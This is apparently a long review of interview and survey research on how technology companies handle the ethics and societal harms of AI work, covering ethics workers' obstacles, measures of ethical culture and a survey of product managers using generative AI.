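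Some companies were starting to involve researchers in formal assessments, usually when they were about to release code or put research into a product. These meetings didn't always go well. A researcher who discussed the release of an image-captioning model with the company's lawyers found the terminology so confusing that it "felt like we needed a translator despite both speaking English". Another discussed misuse of augmented reality with the compliance team and discovered that nobody on the research side knew the relevant platform policies.

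In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to require authors to include a statement on the good and bad effects their work might have on society. A year later it relaxed the rule and put a question about harm into a broader checklist. Sixteen of the 25 researchers said they started thinking about such statements only when a paper's deadline was close. By then they have usually finished the research, so the statement can't do much to change it.

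Participants disagreed about the remedy. One thought researchers would treat conference requirements as checklists until their community had "a norm and culture" of taking the effects of research seriously. An older study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, recounted by Ruster, supports this view. They examined the ethics programmes of the thousand largest American firms on *Fortune* magazine's 1994 list. Most firms had adopted low-cost measures such as codes, but they varied widely in how far they put these into practice. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran concluded that formal programmes depend heavily on informal norms. The researcher who worked on image descriptions wanted stricter controls, such as compliance programmes or performance targets, because product teams ignored everything else.

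Both could be right about different tasks. A compliance rule might stop a product team from ignoring a limitation that researchers have already documented. But discovering a harm nobody has thought of takes more effort and curiosity than a rule can easily require.

### Values in five British companies

The Oxford-led interviews by Maile and colleagues give a much more favourable picture of company culture. Between June 2021 and March 2022, 30 UK employees of five technology companies discussed their employer's values, and whether these guided their actions, in interviews of about an hour each. The companies were a multinational internet provider, two large software companies, a digital services provider and a small recruitment start-up. The project was originally meant to identify which virtues matter most for ethical leadership, but the focus shifted to company values during the analysis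 because most interviewees knew their employer's values well and discussed them at length.

The analysis produced three themes. The first was that employees learn what a value means by watching people who live up to it or conspicuously fail to. One interviewee praised a manager who had taken on an essential but almost invisible role without seeking credit. Another said people who arrived from big American technology firms with "perhaps an ego" could struggle, because the company had something like antibodies against such behaviour. Colleagues wouldn't confront the newcomer, but might remark in the corridor that the behaviour wasn't very collaborative. This resembles Schein's idea that a group teaches its assumptions to new members.

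The second theme was that a company's stated values should describe how it really works. The third was that employees need to share those values. Interviewees also described a willingness to question things. One had become more willing to ask questions because their line manager, who wasn't an expert in the field, asked them too. Another said people constantly challenged company decisions internally.

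Two interviewees disagreed. A company founder dismissed values as "corporatey things" that mainly represented the founder and the board. A graduate recruit said there was little proof that the company acted on its buzzwords.

Maile and colleagues conclude that values support moral conduct when they are in real use. But their interviewees mostly described good behaviour towards colleagues, such as helping when busy, sharing credit, or answering a basic question without laughing. The companies' shared values were teamwork, challenging the status quo and putting the customer first. Challenging the status quo comes closest to anticipation, but some interviewees took it to mean innovation. Employees could live up to all three values without ever considering how a product affects anyone other than colleagues and customers.

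### Why the two studies differ

The two groups of interviewers asked different questions of different people.

| | Deng and colleagues | Maile and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | June to August 2023 | June 2021 to March 2022 |
| Participants | 25 researchers, two of whom had become professors | 30 employees: 13 in engineering, 9 senior managers or directors, 8 in other roles |
| Companies | 12, ten with 25,000 or more employees | 5, from a start-up to a multinational |
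| Recruitment | Personal contacts, mailing lists, referrals | Contacts at each company |
| Main subject | Harm to society | Virtues, leadership and company values |

Much of the difference probably comes from what the interviewees were asked about. People asked how they deal with harm will remember obstacles, while people asked what their company's values mean will look for examples of those values. Maile and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "character strengths" may have encouraged positive answers.

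For *Ethics in corporate research and development*, Stahl, Chatfield and colleagues (2019) also studied European firms, but they asked about responsible innovation. They interviewed 30 key people in information and communication technology and held focus groups at 14 companies. Companies recognised some ethical and social concerns, but often dealt with them piecemeal, concentrating on immediate issues and legal compliance and neglecting broader effects on society. So when interviewers ask about society, European companies don't always look as good as the five British ones did. But these were different companies, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the difference in questions.

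The choice of interviewees also affects the results. Nearly a third of the Oxford interviewees were senior managers or directors, who can presumably challenge a decision more safely than a new researcher can. Contacts inside each company helped select the interviewees, although the project asked for a range of seniority and promised to keep the companies anonymous. Several interviewees said that people who don't share the company's values tend not to stay. If so, interviewers will find that current staff share their company's values, even if the company has changed nobody's mind.

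Company type is a weaker explanation. A small start-up has no distant product division to take over its research, but three of the five British businesses were large. Timing might have contributed, since the Oxford interviews ended before ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and companies began racing to build generative AI.

Both sets of findings could be true of the same company. Its staff might treat one another well and question one another freely, while few of them think about outsiders. An interviewer could test this by asking the Oxford participants about the last time somebody raised a possible harm to people who weren't customers, and what happened next.

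### Repeated interviews and generative AI

Both studies used only one interview per person, so they could not track changes in culture. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, 26 people took part in both rounds. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, whatever their own experience of responsible AI work.

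A newer study may find more concern about ethics than an older one simply because its sample contains more people who care about ethics. Interviewing the same people twice avoids this problem, but others remain. If all the counts are correct, 29 of the first 55 interviewees didn't return, and they may have seen less change. The first interview may have made the other 26 more alert to the subject. A growing sense that ethics is important could also come from the news or new laws as easily as from a change in company culture.

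The review describes a similar trend across separate studies. Before 2023, interviewees often said they discovered biases by chance or discussed them informally. Many in later studies described established procedures for testing fairness, and some had performance targets that included documentation. Several interviewees said they first realised that responsible AI mattered when their company introduced policies on it, while European practitioners often mentioned EU data protection law. These accounts suggest that formal rules can change what employees pay attention to, but Deng and colleagues also found that awareness often did not change priorities in daily work.

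Vaast's interest in moral ambivalence suggests a reason for silence that theories of norms and incentives can leave out, which is that developers may see reasonable arguments for opposing courses of action. The researcher on the age-estimation team might keep quiet because she doesn't know whether a delay would be right. It would protect disabled adults from being locked out but let children use gambling apps for longer. Her doubt would remain even if her team were more willing to speak up or her career were more secure.

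Researchers have begun to interview people who work with generative AI. The review describes user-experience specialists who gave engineers feedback based on what they learned from users of large language models. *Organization Matters* (2025) is a qualitative study of organisational dynamics in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or faulty output.

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) covers people who use generative AI at work, and includes comments on their employer's priorities. One product manager wanted more "willingness to slow down in the name of privacy and security", even if the company lost its early lead in the market. Another wasn't very worried about these risks because Microsoft had solid controls. The researcher at the financial technology company had reasoned similarly. Such trust may be justified,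 but if most employees share it, few will look for harms that the controls miss.

Generative AI also makes it riskier to wait for a product team before thinking about harm. People can use a general-purpose model for so many things that its developers may never know its main uses.

### Reasons, frequency and conduct

Interviews are good at revealing things that never enter a company's records. The junior researcher's worry about the face-swapping algorithm led to no document, bug report or delayed launch, so an outsider who had read every file on the project could have concluded that nobody had thought of the harm. Interviewers can also check what people mean. In a questionnaire, the researcher who confused downstream harm with the privacy of study participants might have ticked a box saying that the team assessed its effects on society.

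A fairly small number of interviews can uncover most of the common obstacles. Suppose a proportion *p* of researchers face an obstacle and would mention it. The chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees mentions it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 25 interviews, an obstacle that affects 10% of researchers has a 93% chance of coming up, and one that affects 2% has a 40% chance.

The same 25 interviews are much weaker evidence of how common an obstacle is. Deng and colleagues found that 23 of their 25 participants misunderstood societal impact. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 74% to 99%. It wasn't random, so the real uncertainty is greater. Counts of how many participants raised a subject are even harder to interpret, because someone who didn't mention layoffs may have been just as afraid of them as someone who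 did.

Interviews can't establish causes, even when interviewees are honest about their reasons. The junior researcher blamed their silence on the manager's excitement, but might have kept quiet under any manager. The researchers who held product teams responsible for harm may have been describing a real lack of control, or excusing themselves from a tedious task. To tell these two explanations apart, someone would have to find out whether researchers who attend product meetings raise more concerns there.

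Conduct is the hardest thing to judge from interviews. Employees at the British companies said they often challenged decisions, but nobody counted the challenges or the decisions that changed as a result. Deng and colleagues heard the researchers' side of each dispute but not the product teams'. The manager who wanted the vision model released might have said that the team never explained the problem with gender, or that it had promised a fix for the next version. Interviewing both sides of the same project and comparing successive versions of its design documents would show which account was closer to the truth.

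## Interviews with staff employed to promote ethics

An ethics worker is an employee whose job is to bring ethical or social considerations into research or products. Some check whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than for another. Others write policies, train colleagues, review products before launch or advise the teams that build them. Unlike the junior researcher who kept quiet about the face-swapping algorithm, ethics workers regularly find out how their company responds to concerns, because their job is to ask colleagues for time, data and sometimes a delay. Their accounts show which requests companies grant and who turns down the rest.

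*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers. Their companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics workers but often didn't act on their recommendations. Ali and colleagues treat this as a case of decoupling and trace it to weak support from senior managers and to three barriers: companies put product launches first, ethics is hard to express in metrics, and frequent reorganisations break up working relationships. For example, suppose the researcher at the invented age-estimation company takes her eleven misclassified adults to an ethics worker, who wants the company to test the software on people with hand tremors before launch.

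### Product launches

Product managers decide how a team spends its time, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Ethics workers sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for a fairness test from its own budget, and they met resistance when their advice threatened the schedule. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, told Ali and colleagues that nobody was antagonistic, but that teams were under pressure to launch. Consultations went better at the idea stage, but teams often asked for advice only after training the model.

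Some managers saw no need for advice. A director at a large company said its teams had their own standards and that ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

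At the age-estimation company, a proper test would take six weeks, but the launch is three weeks away. The product manager agrees that the problem sounds serious and offers to run the test after the launch. Nobody has rejected the concern, but the software will launch unchanged, and the team will then have to weigh the test against whatever it plans to build next.

### Metrics

Many companies judge teams by their contribution to a "North Star" metric, a headline number such as revenue or monthly users. James, a doctoral student, interned at a company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its products unchanged than by adding friction to make them safer. He never saw evidence that concrete, and without it the company defaulted to increasing engagement.

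Product teams also worried that fairness work would make their models less accurate, although Dave, who worked on trust and safety, hadn't found this in practice. When one ethics worker recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, but often neither the law nor research specified one.

A made-up example shows how an overall error rate can hide the problem with tremors. Suppose 0.5% of adult users have a tremor, and the software misclassifies 30% of them as children but only 2% of other adults. The error rate for all adults is 0.005 × 30% + 0.995 × 2%, or about 2.14%. If engineers reduced the error rate for people with tremors to 2%, the overall rate would fall to 2%. A team rewarded for average accuracy would gain only 0.14 percentage points from months of work.

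Measuring the problem is also expensive. The team needs about 320 adults with tremors to estimate a 30% error rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. A random sample of adult users would need about 65,000 people to include that many. The ethics worker could instead recruit volunteers through a patients' organisation, but would need money from the product manager, who wants evidence of a serious problem before paying for the test that would provide that evidence.

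### Reorganisations

James had three bosses during his three-month internship. He couldn't access knowledge that would have kept him from repeating projects others had already tried. Such reorganisations are meant to help a company respond quickly to change, but ethics workers without formal authority depend on people who know and trust them.

Suppose the ethics worker at the age-estimation company wins over a product manager with a budget, an engineer who understands the model and a lawyer who can approve the use of health data. The test and the repair will take two quarters. If each of these three people has an 80% chance of staying in their job each quarter, and they move independently, the chance that all three are still there after two quarters is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If reorganisations always move them together, the chance is 0.8², or 64%. Each time one of them leaves, the ethics worker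 has to persuade a successor who has a new launch date.

A formal requirement would remain in place after these departures. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said their companies had begun to require an impact assessment at the start of development, with a committee reviewing sensitive uses. They usually liked this arrangement. Interviewees were less sure about checklists. They thought a checklist wouldn't necessarily change a product but could alert experts, who would then talk to the team.

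### The personal cost of objecting

Ethics workers who fail to persuade others can appeal to senior leaders, but this puts their own positions at risk. Sam called it risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". Dave had started AI ethics work at a previous company but left because he expected to be the one to find a serious fault just before or after a launch, and then in effect to have to become a whistleblower with no protection. He thought companies put this pressure on people who were often too junior to make such decisions.

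Many interviewees said the pressure was greatest for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to speak up whenever she thought something terrible was happening. She also said an engineering norm allowed people to tear colleagues down instead of criticising them thoughtfully, and that she had to answer hostile comments gracefully.

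The friendly but unhelpful product teams fit the theory that incentives matter more than norms, since people who approved of ethics work still put their launch targets first. Ayesha's experience suggests that norms are also a problem in their own right, because a company could add fairness to its performance targets and she could still face colleagues who see contempt as a sign of rigour.

### Current and hoped-for practice in 2019

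For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. The interviewees worked in engineering, law, policy, product management and other functions, and 21 were in the United States. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and fourteen worked on it alone. The researchers asked how the work had developed, who was accountable for it, how the company rewarded it and what would make it more effective. They sorted the answers into common practice, less common "emerging" practice, and what interviewees hoped companies would do in future.

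| Question | Common practice | Emerging practice | Hoped-for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the company act? | After pressure from the media or regulators | Before problems become public | Early, using company-wide methods for anticipating risks |
| How does it measure success? | By revenue and poorly informed trade-offs with performance | With company-wide measures for responsible AI projects | By results that include effects on society |
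| What structures does it rely on? | Unclear roles, with nobody accountable | Support added to existing structures | Responsible AI in every product process |
| How does it resolve tensions? | Individually, with incentives at odds with the company's mission | Through rigid incentives that discourage people from tackling them | In line with its mission and values |

Rakova and colleagues warn that some emerging practices lead away from the hoped-for future. A company can set up a formal process for ethical questions and still give its teams incentives to avoid them. Some interviewees thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than a lack of metrics.

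The last column lists changes wanted by people who would gain time, money and standing if companies made them. The interviews don't test whether companies that work this way build less harmful products, but they do show that the burden in 2019 fell on the staff doing this work. A few interviewees described stress from the work, and some had left their organisations by October 2020.

Rakova and colleagues also presented early results at a machine-learning conference workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have the power to stop a project, with nobody able to overrule them.

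### Soft resistance

*Values by Design Imaginaries* (Wong, 2020), a doctoral dissertation on user-experience professionals, describes a company that had already given a team a power of this kind and then taken it away. User-experience professionals study how people use a product and design what they see. Wong interviewed 12 of them between July 2018 and August 2019, mostly employees of large technology companies, and attended 12 industry meetups. Wong chose the interviewees because they already regarded social values as part of their work, though not all of them were ethics workers by title.

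At a company that made business software, an accessibility team reviewed each release, roughly every four months, and could block it or order changes. Many designers resented the team and called it the "accessibility police". The company then reduced the team's role to education and voluntary reviews, and told it not to give feedback on design. Wong heard this from a senior designer and from Francine, a former member of the team. Wong also uses the pseudonym Francine for the employee who drafted the letter about migrant families.

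Wong thinks the team lost its power partly because it failed to manage its colleagues' feelings. Unequal power could explain the loss equally well, since the team burdened product groups that mattered more to the company than it did. Either way, the team's veto didn't last without informal support. But while the team had the veto, it could get a product changed without first persuading anyone.

Most of Wong's interviewees had no such veto and used what he calls soft resistance. They tried to change their company from inside, using arguments and procedures it already accepted. Britney, a user researcher, worried that a product would make life worse for the office workers who had to use it all day. She didn't expect this to persuade product managers, so she instead warned them about bad press and damage to "trust", one of the company's official values.

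In a 2021 article, *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals’ Values Work*, Wong sorts the tactics by three goals. Some make room for user-experience staff to work on values. Others make values visible to colleagues, whether as Britney did or through metrics and carefully presented user research. The rest try to change how the company works. For example, Genevieve, a product designer, worked on changing her company's standard contract. Unlike changes to a screen design, contract clauses can let a company cut off customers who use its software in ways its policies forbid.

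Wong calls the resistance soft because it is partial. Britney challenged a decision but accepted that the company would judge it by its own interests. Some attempts changed little. Henry, a lead designer at an educational technology company, ran a brainstorming exercise inspired by the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*, but it changed neither the product nor how the company developed it. He still hoped such exercises would build agreement that ethics mattered.

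Soft resistance also tires people out. Isabel, a former in-house researcher, said people in that job could get a reputation as a "Debbie downer" for bringing up problems. She found it easier to be critical as an outside consultant, because she could deliver the bad news and leave.

### What had changed by 2025

These three groups of interviews took place between 2018 and about 2022, and companies have since given ethics work more formal support. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and those published from 2023 onwards describe established fairness testing and dedicated engineers, designers, policy analysts and ethics specialists. They also report mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees, and some leading firms apply responsible AI criteria when they buy software. Many participants in early studies had never heard of the fairness-testing toolkits that researchers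 showed them, whereas many in recent studies already used such tools and adapted them to their own products.

Some of what Rakova's interviewees described as emerging had therefore become more common. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The review counts 54 papers published before 2023, so even if all of them reported low priority, at least 67 of the 107 later papers must have done so too. Many of these papers draw on interviews from a year or more before publication, and a paper counts whether one participant or every participant complained. The complaint is widespread across studies, but the figure doesn't measure what share of companies neglect the work.

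Studies describe problems similar to those Ali and colleagues heard about: teams with too few staff, evaluations squeezed into a product team's schedule, and ethics workers who burn out from taking on tasks beyond their own jobs. Start-ups have even more trouble than large companies finding time and money for the work.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. They asked separately whether ethics workers had established new practices and whether those practices had influenced products. Ethics workers often succeeded in spreading standard documents, release procedures and reusable tools. They had much less influence on product decisions, because they didn't own the products, depended on leaders' support, and found it hard to convince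 others of harms that hadn't happened yet. This is evidence, though only from interviews, that a company can change its procedures for anticipating harm without much change in what it builds.

### How ethics workers win support

Deng and colleagues identify four ways in which practitioners persuade teams and leaders to support responsible AI: making the work easier, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and citing regulation. The first mostly depends on better tools. The other three are arguments about the company's interests, and each is more persuasive for some harms than for others.

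Ethics workers often present a problem as a matter of profit or quality. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a fault is much cheaper before launch than after.

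Customer demand can be more immediate. The review cites two recent studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. But appealing to customer demand favours people who buy the product. The age-estimation company's customers are apps. A dating app might complain about losing paying members, but it may not notice when the software turns away a disabled adult at the first attempt, because that person never becomes a member.

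Regulation gives leaders a reason to act that doesn't depend on an ethics worker's popularity. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation would make leaders take ethics more seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties. Several also wanted legal standards that would settle questions such as how large a gap in accuracy is acceptable. They worried about rules that fit some companies badly, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic data. According to Deng and colleagues, companies often create policies and hire staff to prepare for a law before anyone enforces it.

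Critics object that a company learns from all these arguments to protect itself rather than the people its products affect. Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies said that appeals to profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. Ahlawat and colleagues similarly found that arguments based on regulation and product quality change some products but leave a "minimum viable ethics" that can't deal with moral questions outside compliance and quality.

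The invented case shows how this can happen even when everyone calculates honestly. Suppose making the software work for people with tremors would cost $200,000. Locking them out loses the company $60,000 in business and carries a 2% chance of a scandal costing $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000. The repair would save $160,000, which is less than it costs, so the business case fails however much the people affected would gain.

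Now suppose a new law gives companies that have done no disability testing a 10% chance of a $1 million fine. Repairing the software would save another $100,000 in expected costs, leaving the company $60,000 better off than doing nothing. But if a $20,000 test on ten people also satisfied the regulator, it would leave the company $80,000 better off. The company would therefore choose the test and leave the software as it is, even though the test is far too small to measure the problem. If the law required a test large enough to detect the problem and a repair if it found one, the small test would no longer protect the company, and the repair would be the better choice. Deng and colleagues recommend regulation along these lines, under which companies would have to show how they acted on the risks they identified.

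Ethics workers can reply that the business case is often the only argument their colleagues will accept. They can also take some hope from Schein's theory, since a practice adopted for commercial reasons could become an assumption that nobody questions. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought this had gone well in privacy and security. But the scholar Ari Waldman, whom Ahlawat and colleagues cite, found that companies produced extensive privacy documentation while keeping privacy staff away from product decisions, so users gained little protection.

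The objection is strongest for harms that cost the company little, such as those to small groups or people who aren't customers. Self-interest may be enough to make a company fix a fault that would also drive away many customers. The evidence comes mostly from practitioners' judgements, and none of these studies compared the outcomes of similar concerns that ethics workers argued for in different ways.

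### Who agrees to speak

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. The people who accepted may have been unusually frustrated or unusually committed. If 40% of ethics workers were badly frustrated and were twice as likely as the others to accept an interview, they would make up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, of the sample.

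Recruitment by referral can add to the problem, because people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views. Both Ali's and Rakova's groups relied partly on referrals. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, instead used a recruitment agency that advertised widely and selected people by quota, with criteria such as role, gender and size of organisation. Their 23 interviewees, from 10 organisations, still described heavy burdens, whether management or staff had initiated the responsible AI work. This makes it less likely that the complaints are confined to one network of friends. But Varanasi and Goyal also chose people with experience of responsible AI work, so their study doesn't show how people without that experience see the subject.

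Other kinds of selection could make companies look better than they are. Lawyers may have advised the people with the most serious stories to say nothing. Companies that never hired an ethics worker hardly appear in these studies, and their products may get less scrutiny than any described here.

Interviewers could rely less on interviewees' memory and mood by asking for a record of the changes they have requested. Laura, one of Wong's interviewees, kept an "ethical debt tracker" at her educational technology company, a list of changes she had requested on ethical grounds that colleagues had postponed. If every ethics worker at a company recorded their requests for a year and what happened to each, researchers could count how many led to changes and see whether launches, metrics or reorganisations had stopped the others.

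## Surveys of practitioners and of ethical culture

Surveys can show how many employees share ethics workers' views of their company, which interviews with a few dozen of those workers can't. Researchers first have to turn culture into questions with countable answers. Business ethicists had done this about a decade before the first surveys on responsible AI.

### Turning ethical culture into a score

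Muel Kaptein, a business ethicist at Erasmus University Rotterdam, introduced the Corporate Ethical Virtues scale in *Developing and testing a measure for the ethical culture of organizations* (2008). He adapted an Aristotelian account of virtue to organisations and named eight virtues, meaning conditions that encourage managers and employees to act ethically. Employees rate statements about their workplace from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and researchers average the ratings for each virtue.

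Kaptein's Corporate Ethical Virtues scale has 58 statements. In 2013 DeBode and colleagues shortened it to 32, keeping the four most closely tied to each virtue. Huhtala, Kangas and colleagues, including Kaptein, tested the short version in Finland in *The shortened Corporate Ethical Virtues scale* (2018).

| Virtue | What it covers | A typical statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Knowing what conduct the organisation expects | I know how to treat confidential information |
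| Congruency of supervisors | The example set by one's own manager | My supervisor keeps promises |
| Congruency of senior management | The example set at the top | Senior managers would not approve illegal acts to reach a business goal |
| Feasibility | Enough resources, and no pressure to do wrong | Nobody pushes me to break rules |
| Supportability | Trust and shared commitment | My colleagues take our standards seriously |
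| Transparency | Whether people find out about misconduct | If my manager broke a rule, somebody would notice |
| Discussability | Room to raise ethical questions | We have plenty of chances to talk about moral dilemmas |
| Sanctionability | Rewards and punishments | People here gain from behaving ethically |

If the researcher on the invented age-estimation team rated the four discussability statements 5, 5, 3 and 4, her score for that virtue would be 4.25.

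Ethical climate scales measure which considerations, such as profit, the law or colleagues' welfare, people use to decide what is right. Huhtala and colleagues report that the best-fitting statistical model in a later study by Kaptein kept climate, culture and formal ethics programmes separate.

Researchers use factor analysis to check that the eight virtues are distinct. It tests whether answers to statements about the same virtue rise and fall together. Kaptein began with 96 statements and discarded the weaker ones after two rounds of testing. A survey of 725 employees then supported the eight-part structure. Huhtala and colleagues found the same structure among 237 managers and 256 school psychologists. Their eight-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.91, just above the usual threshold of 0.90, while a model with one general factor reached only 0.64. A Lithuanian study found five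 factors, although it used a method that can't test a structure specified in advance.

The virtues still overlap a great deal. Among the Finnish managers, discussability and sanctionability had a correlation of 0.92. This makes it hard to separate the effects of norms and incentives, because discussability mostly reflects norms, while sanctionability includes rewards and discipline. Researchers would need 1 / (1 − 0.92²), or about 6.5, times as many respondents to estimate the two effects as precisely as if the virtues were unrelated. If a company reports only a total score, researchers can't separate the effects at all.

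Scores also depend on who answers. The managers gave higher average scores than the psychologists on seven of the eight virtues, including 4.60 against 3.65 for the example set by senior management. Huhtala and colleagues had expected managers to be more positive, partly because managers identify more closely with their organisation. But the managers were mostly men working in private companies, while the psychologists worked in the public sector and were nearly all women, so the comparison can't show how ratings differ between levels of one company.

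Huhtala and colleagues summarise an earlier survey of 2,146 employees at a single organisation, in which differences between departments accounted for 12% to 27% of the variation in scores. Members of a department partly shared a view of its culture, but most of the variation was between people in the same department.

None of the 32 statements in the short version is about anticipation, so the age-estimation team could score 6 on every virtue without having considered hand tremors. One statement concerns dealing responsibly with outsiders, but most concern misconduct and how people inside the organisation behave.

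### What the scores predict about misconduct

*Understanding unethical behavior by unraveling ethical culture* (Kaptein, 2011) used the eight virtues to explain unethical behaviour that people had observed at work. The sample was 341 groups of three, each with a manager and two direct reports. Higher scores on six of the virtues were associated with less observed misconduct, while clarity and transparency had no significant relationship with it.

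The result for clarity is consistent with the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which a professional code had no observable effect on developers' decisions. Many employees may already know the rules. The Finnish managers rated clarity 5.13 out of 6, higher than any other virtue, which leaves little room for improvement.

Transparency may matter more than Kaptein's result suggests, because it affects how much misconduct people see. Suppose employees in a secretive department commit ten violations a year and colleagues notice 30% of them. In a more open department, employees commit six and colleagues notice 50%. Colleagues would report three violations in each department, although employees in the open one commit 40% fewer.

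Kaptein's finding links culture to wrongdoing that colleagues can recognise. The tremor problem is a different sort of failure because it arose without anyone on the team breaking a rule. A culture that discourages expense fraud won't necessarily lead engineers to check which users account for their error rates.

### Product managers and generative AI

A more recent survey, funded by Google, is closer to the subject of this report. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) studied which organisational conditions are associated with responsible use of generative AI. The 303 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and received $4 for a questionnaire of about 15 minutes. They had to work in product management and either use generative AI in their jobs or put it into products.

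Only 49% of the respondents described themselves as product managers. Another 24% worked in product marketing, and the rest included designers and engineers. About 20% worked in information technology, and many others worked in manufacturing, retail and finance. The survey therefore covers people who use generative AI in many kinds of business, and provides less evidence about those who build it at large technology companies. Smith and colleagues also interviewed 25 product managers, 80% of whom worked in the technology industry.

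Survey respondents ticked the responsible practices they followed, and then ticked which of four conditions existed at their organisation:

- leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI
- principles for responsible or ethical AI
- policies on the use of generative AI
- clear incentives for using it responsibly

Smith and colleagues analysed eight practices with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome differ when a condition is present. Leadership commitment, principles and policies were each associated with greater use of all eight practices. The odds ratios ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 for leadership commitment and from 1.83 to 7.06 for principles, where the highest was for taking training in responsible AI. The odds ratio between policies and adversarial testing, or red teaming, was 14.44.

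People who reported clear incentives were more likely to follow six of the practices, especially auditing AI tools, but no more likely to consider data privacy or to document models so that others could understand them. Smith and colleagues think this is because a product manager can consider privacy without help, perhaps by reading a model's terms of service, whereas an audit needs staff, money and approval from superiors.

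This is weak evidence against the view that incentives matter more than norms. Respondents ticked the box for incentives if they knew of some reward for responsible use. The question didn't cover rewards for launching quickly, and interviewees said they were under pressure to ship products fast. A company can offer a small bonus for responsible AI and a much larger one for meeting the launch date.

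In the interviews, product managers described themselves as "guardrails" who keep to standards that senior leaders set. But the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to persuade product managers to give them time and money. Smith and colleagues point out that if engineers leave ethical decisions to product managers, and product managers leave them to executives, it is unclear who takes responsibility. On the age-estimation team, for example, the researcher might assume that the product manager had accepted the risk of turning away disabled adults, while the product manager assumed that someone senior would have objected.

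### What an odds ratio means

The abstract of *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely" under the right conditions. The figure is an odds ratio, so "more likely" exaggerates the difference in probability unless the practice is rare.

The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 20% of people without committed leaders test their AI tools for bias. Their odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 4.42, the odds for people with committed leaders are 0.25 × 4.42, or 1.105. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, which here is 1.105 / 2.105, or about 52%. Multiplying 20% by 4.42 would wrongly give 88%.

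The same odds ratio can correspond to larger or smaller percentage-point differences, depending on how common a practice was to begin with. The starting rates below are invented.

| Odds ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.94 (lowest for leadership commitment) | 9% | 33% | 66% |
| 4.42 (highest for leadership commitment) | 19% | 52% | 82% |
| 7.06 (highest for principles) | 27% | 64% | 88% |
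| 14.44 (policies and adversarial testing) | 43% | 78% | 94% |

If 20% of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean the practice was about four times as common at those with a policy. That is still a large difference, but its cause is harder to establish.

### Other explanations for the associations

Smith and colleagues write that leadership commitment and principles "enable" responsible action, but the same associations could arise if the practices came first. For example, a few engineers might start testing a chatbot for harmful answers and impress an executive with their results, after which the company writes a policy. A survey taken afterwards would record both the policy and the testing but couldn't show which came first.

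Practising responsible AI can also make people more aware of what their company offers. One product manager, whom Smith and colleagues call Danny, looked up his company's principles on Google when an interviewer asked about them. In the survey, a colleague who had taken a training course might tick the box for principles while Danny left it blank. The odds ratio would then partly measure who had heard of the principles.

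Some conditions and practices may result from the same decision. Smith and colleagues suggest that companies may release principles and training together, or adopt a policy alongside adversarial testing. If a policy requires the testing, a strong association between the two shows that people follow the rule, but it is little evidence of shared norms. Company size could also produce this association, because a large firm can more easily afford both lawyers to write a policy and specialists to attack its models.

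The most serious weakness is that the same person reported both the supposed cause and its effect. Respondents may tick more boxes in both lists because they want to look responsible, or because they take more care with questionnaires. In an invented example, half the respondents are thorough and have a 70% chance of ticking any given box, while the other half are in a hurry and have a 10% chance. Within each half, ticking one box is unrelated to ticking another. Yet across the whole group, someone who ticks one box has a 62.5% chance of ticking another, compared with 25% for someone who leaves the first blank.

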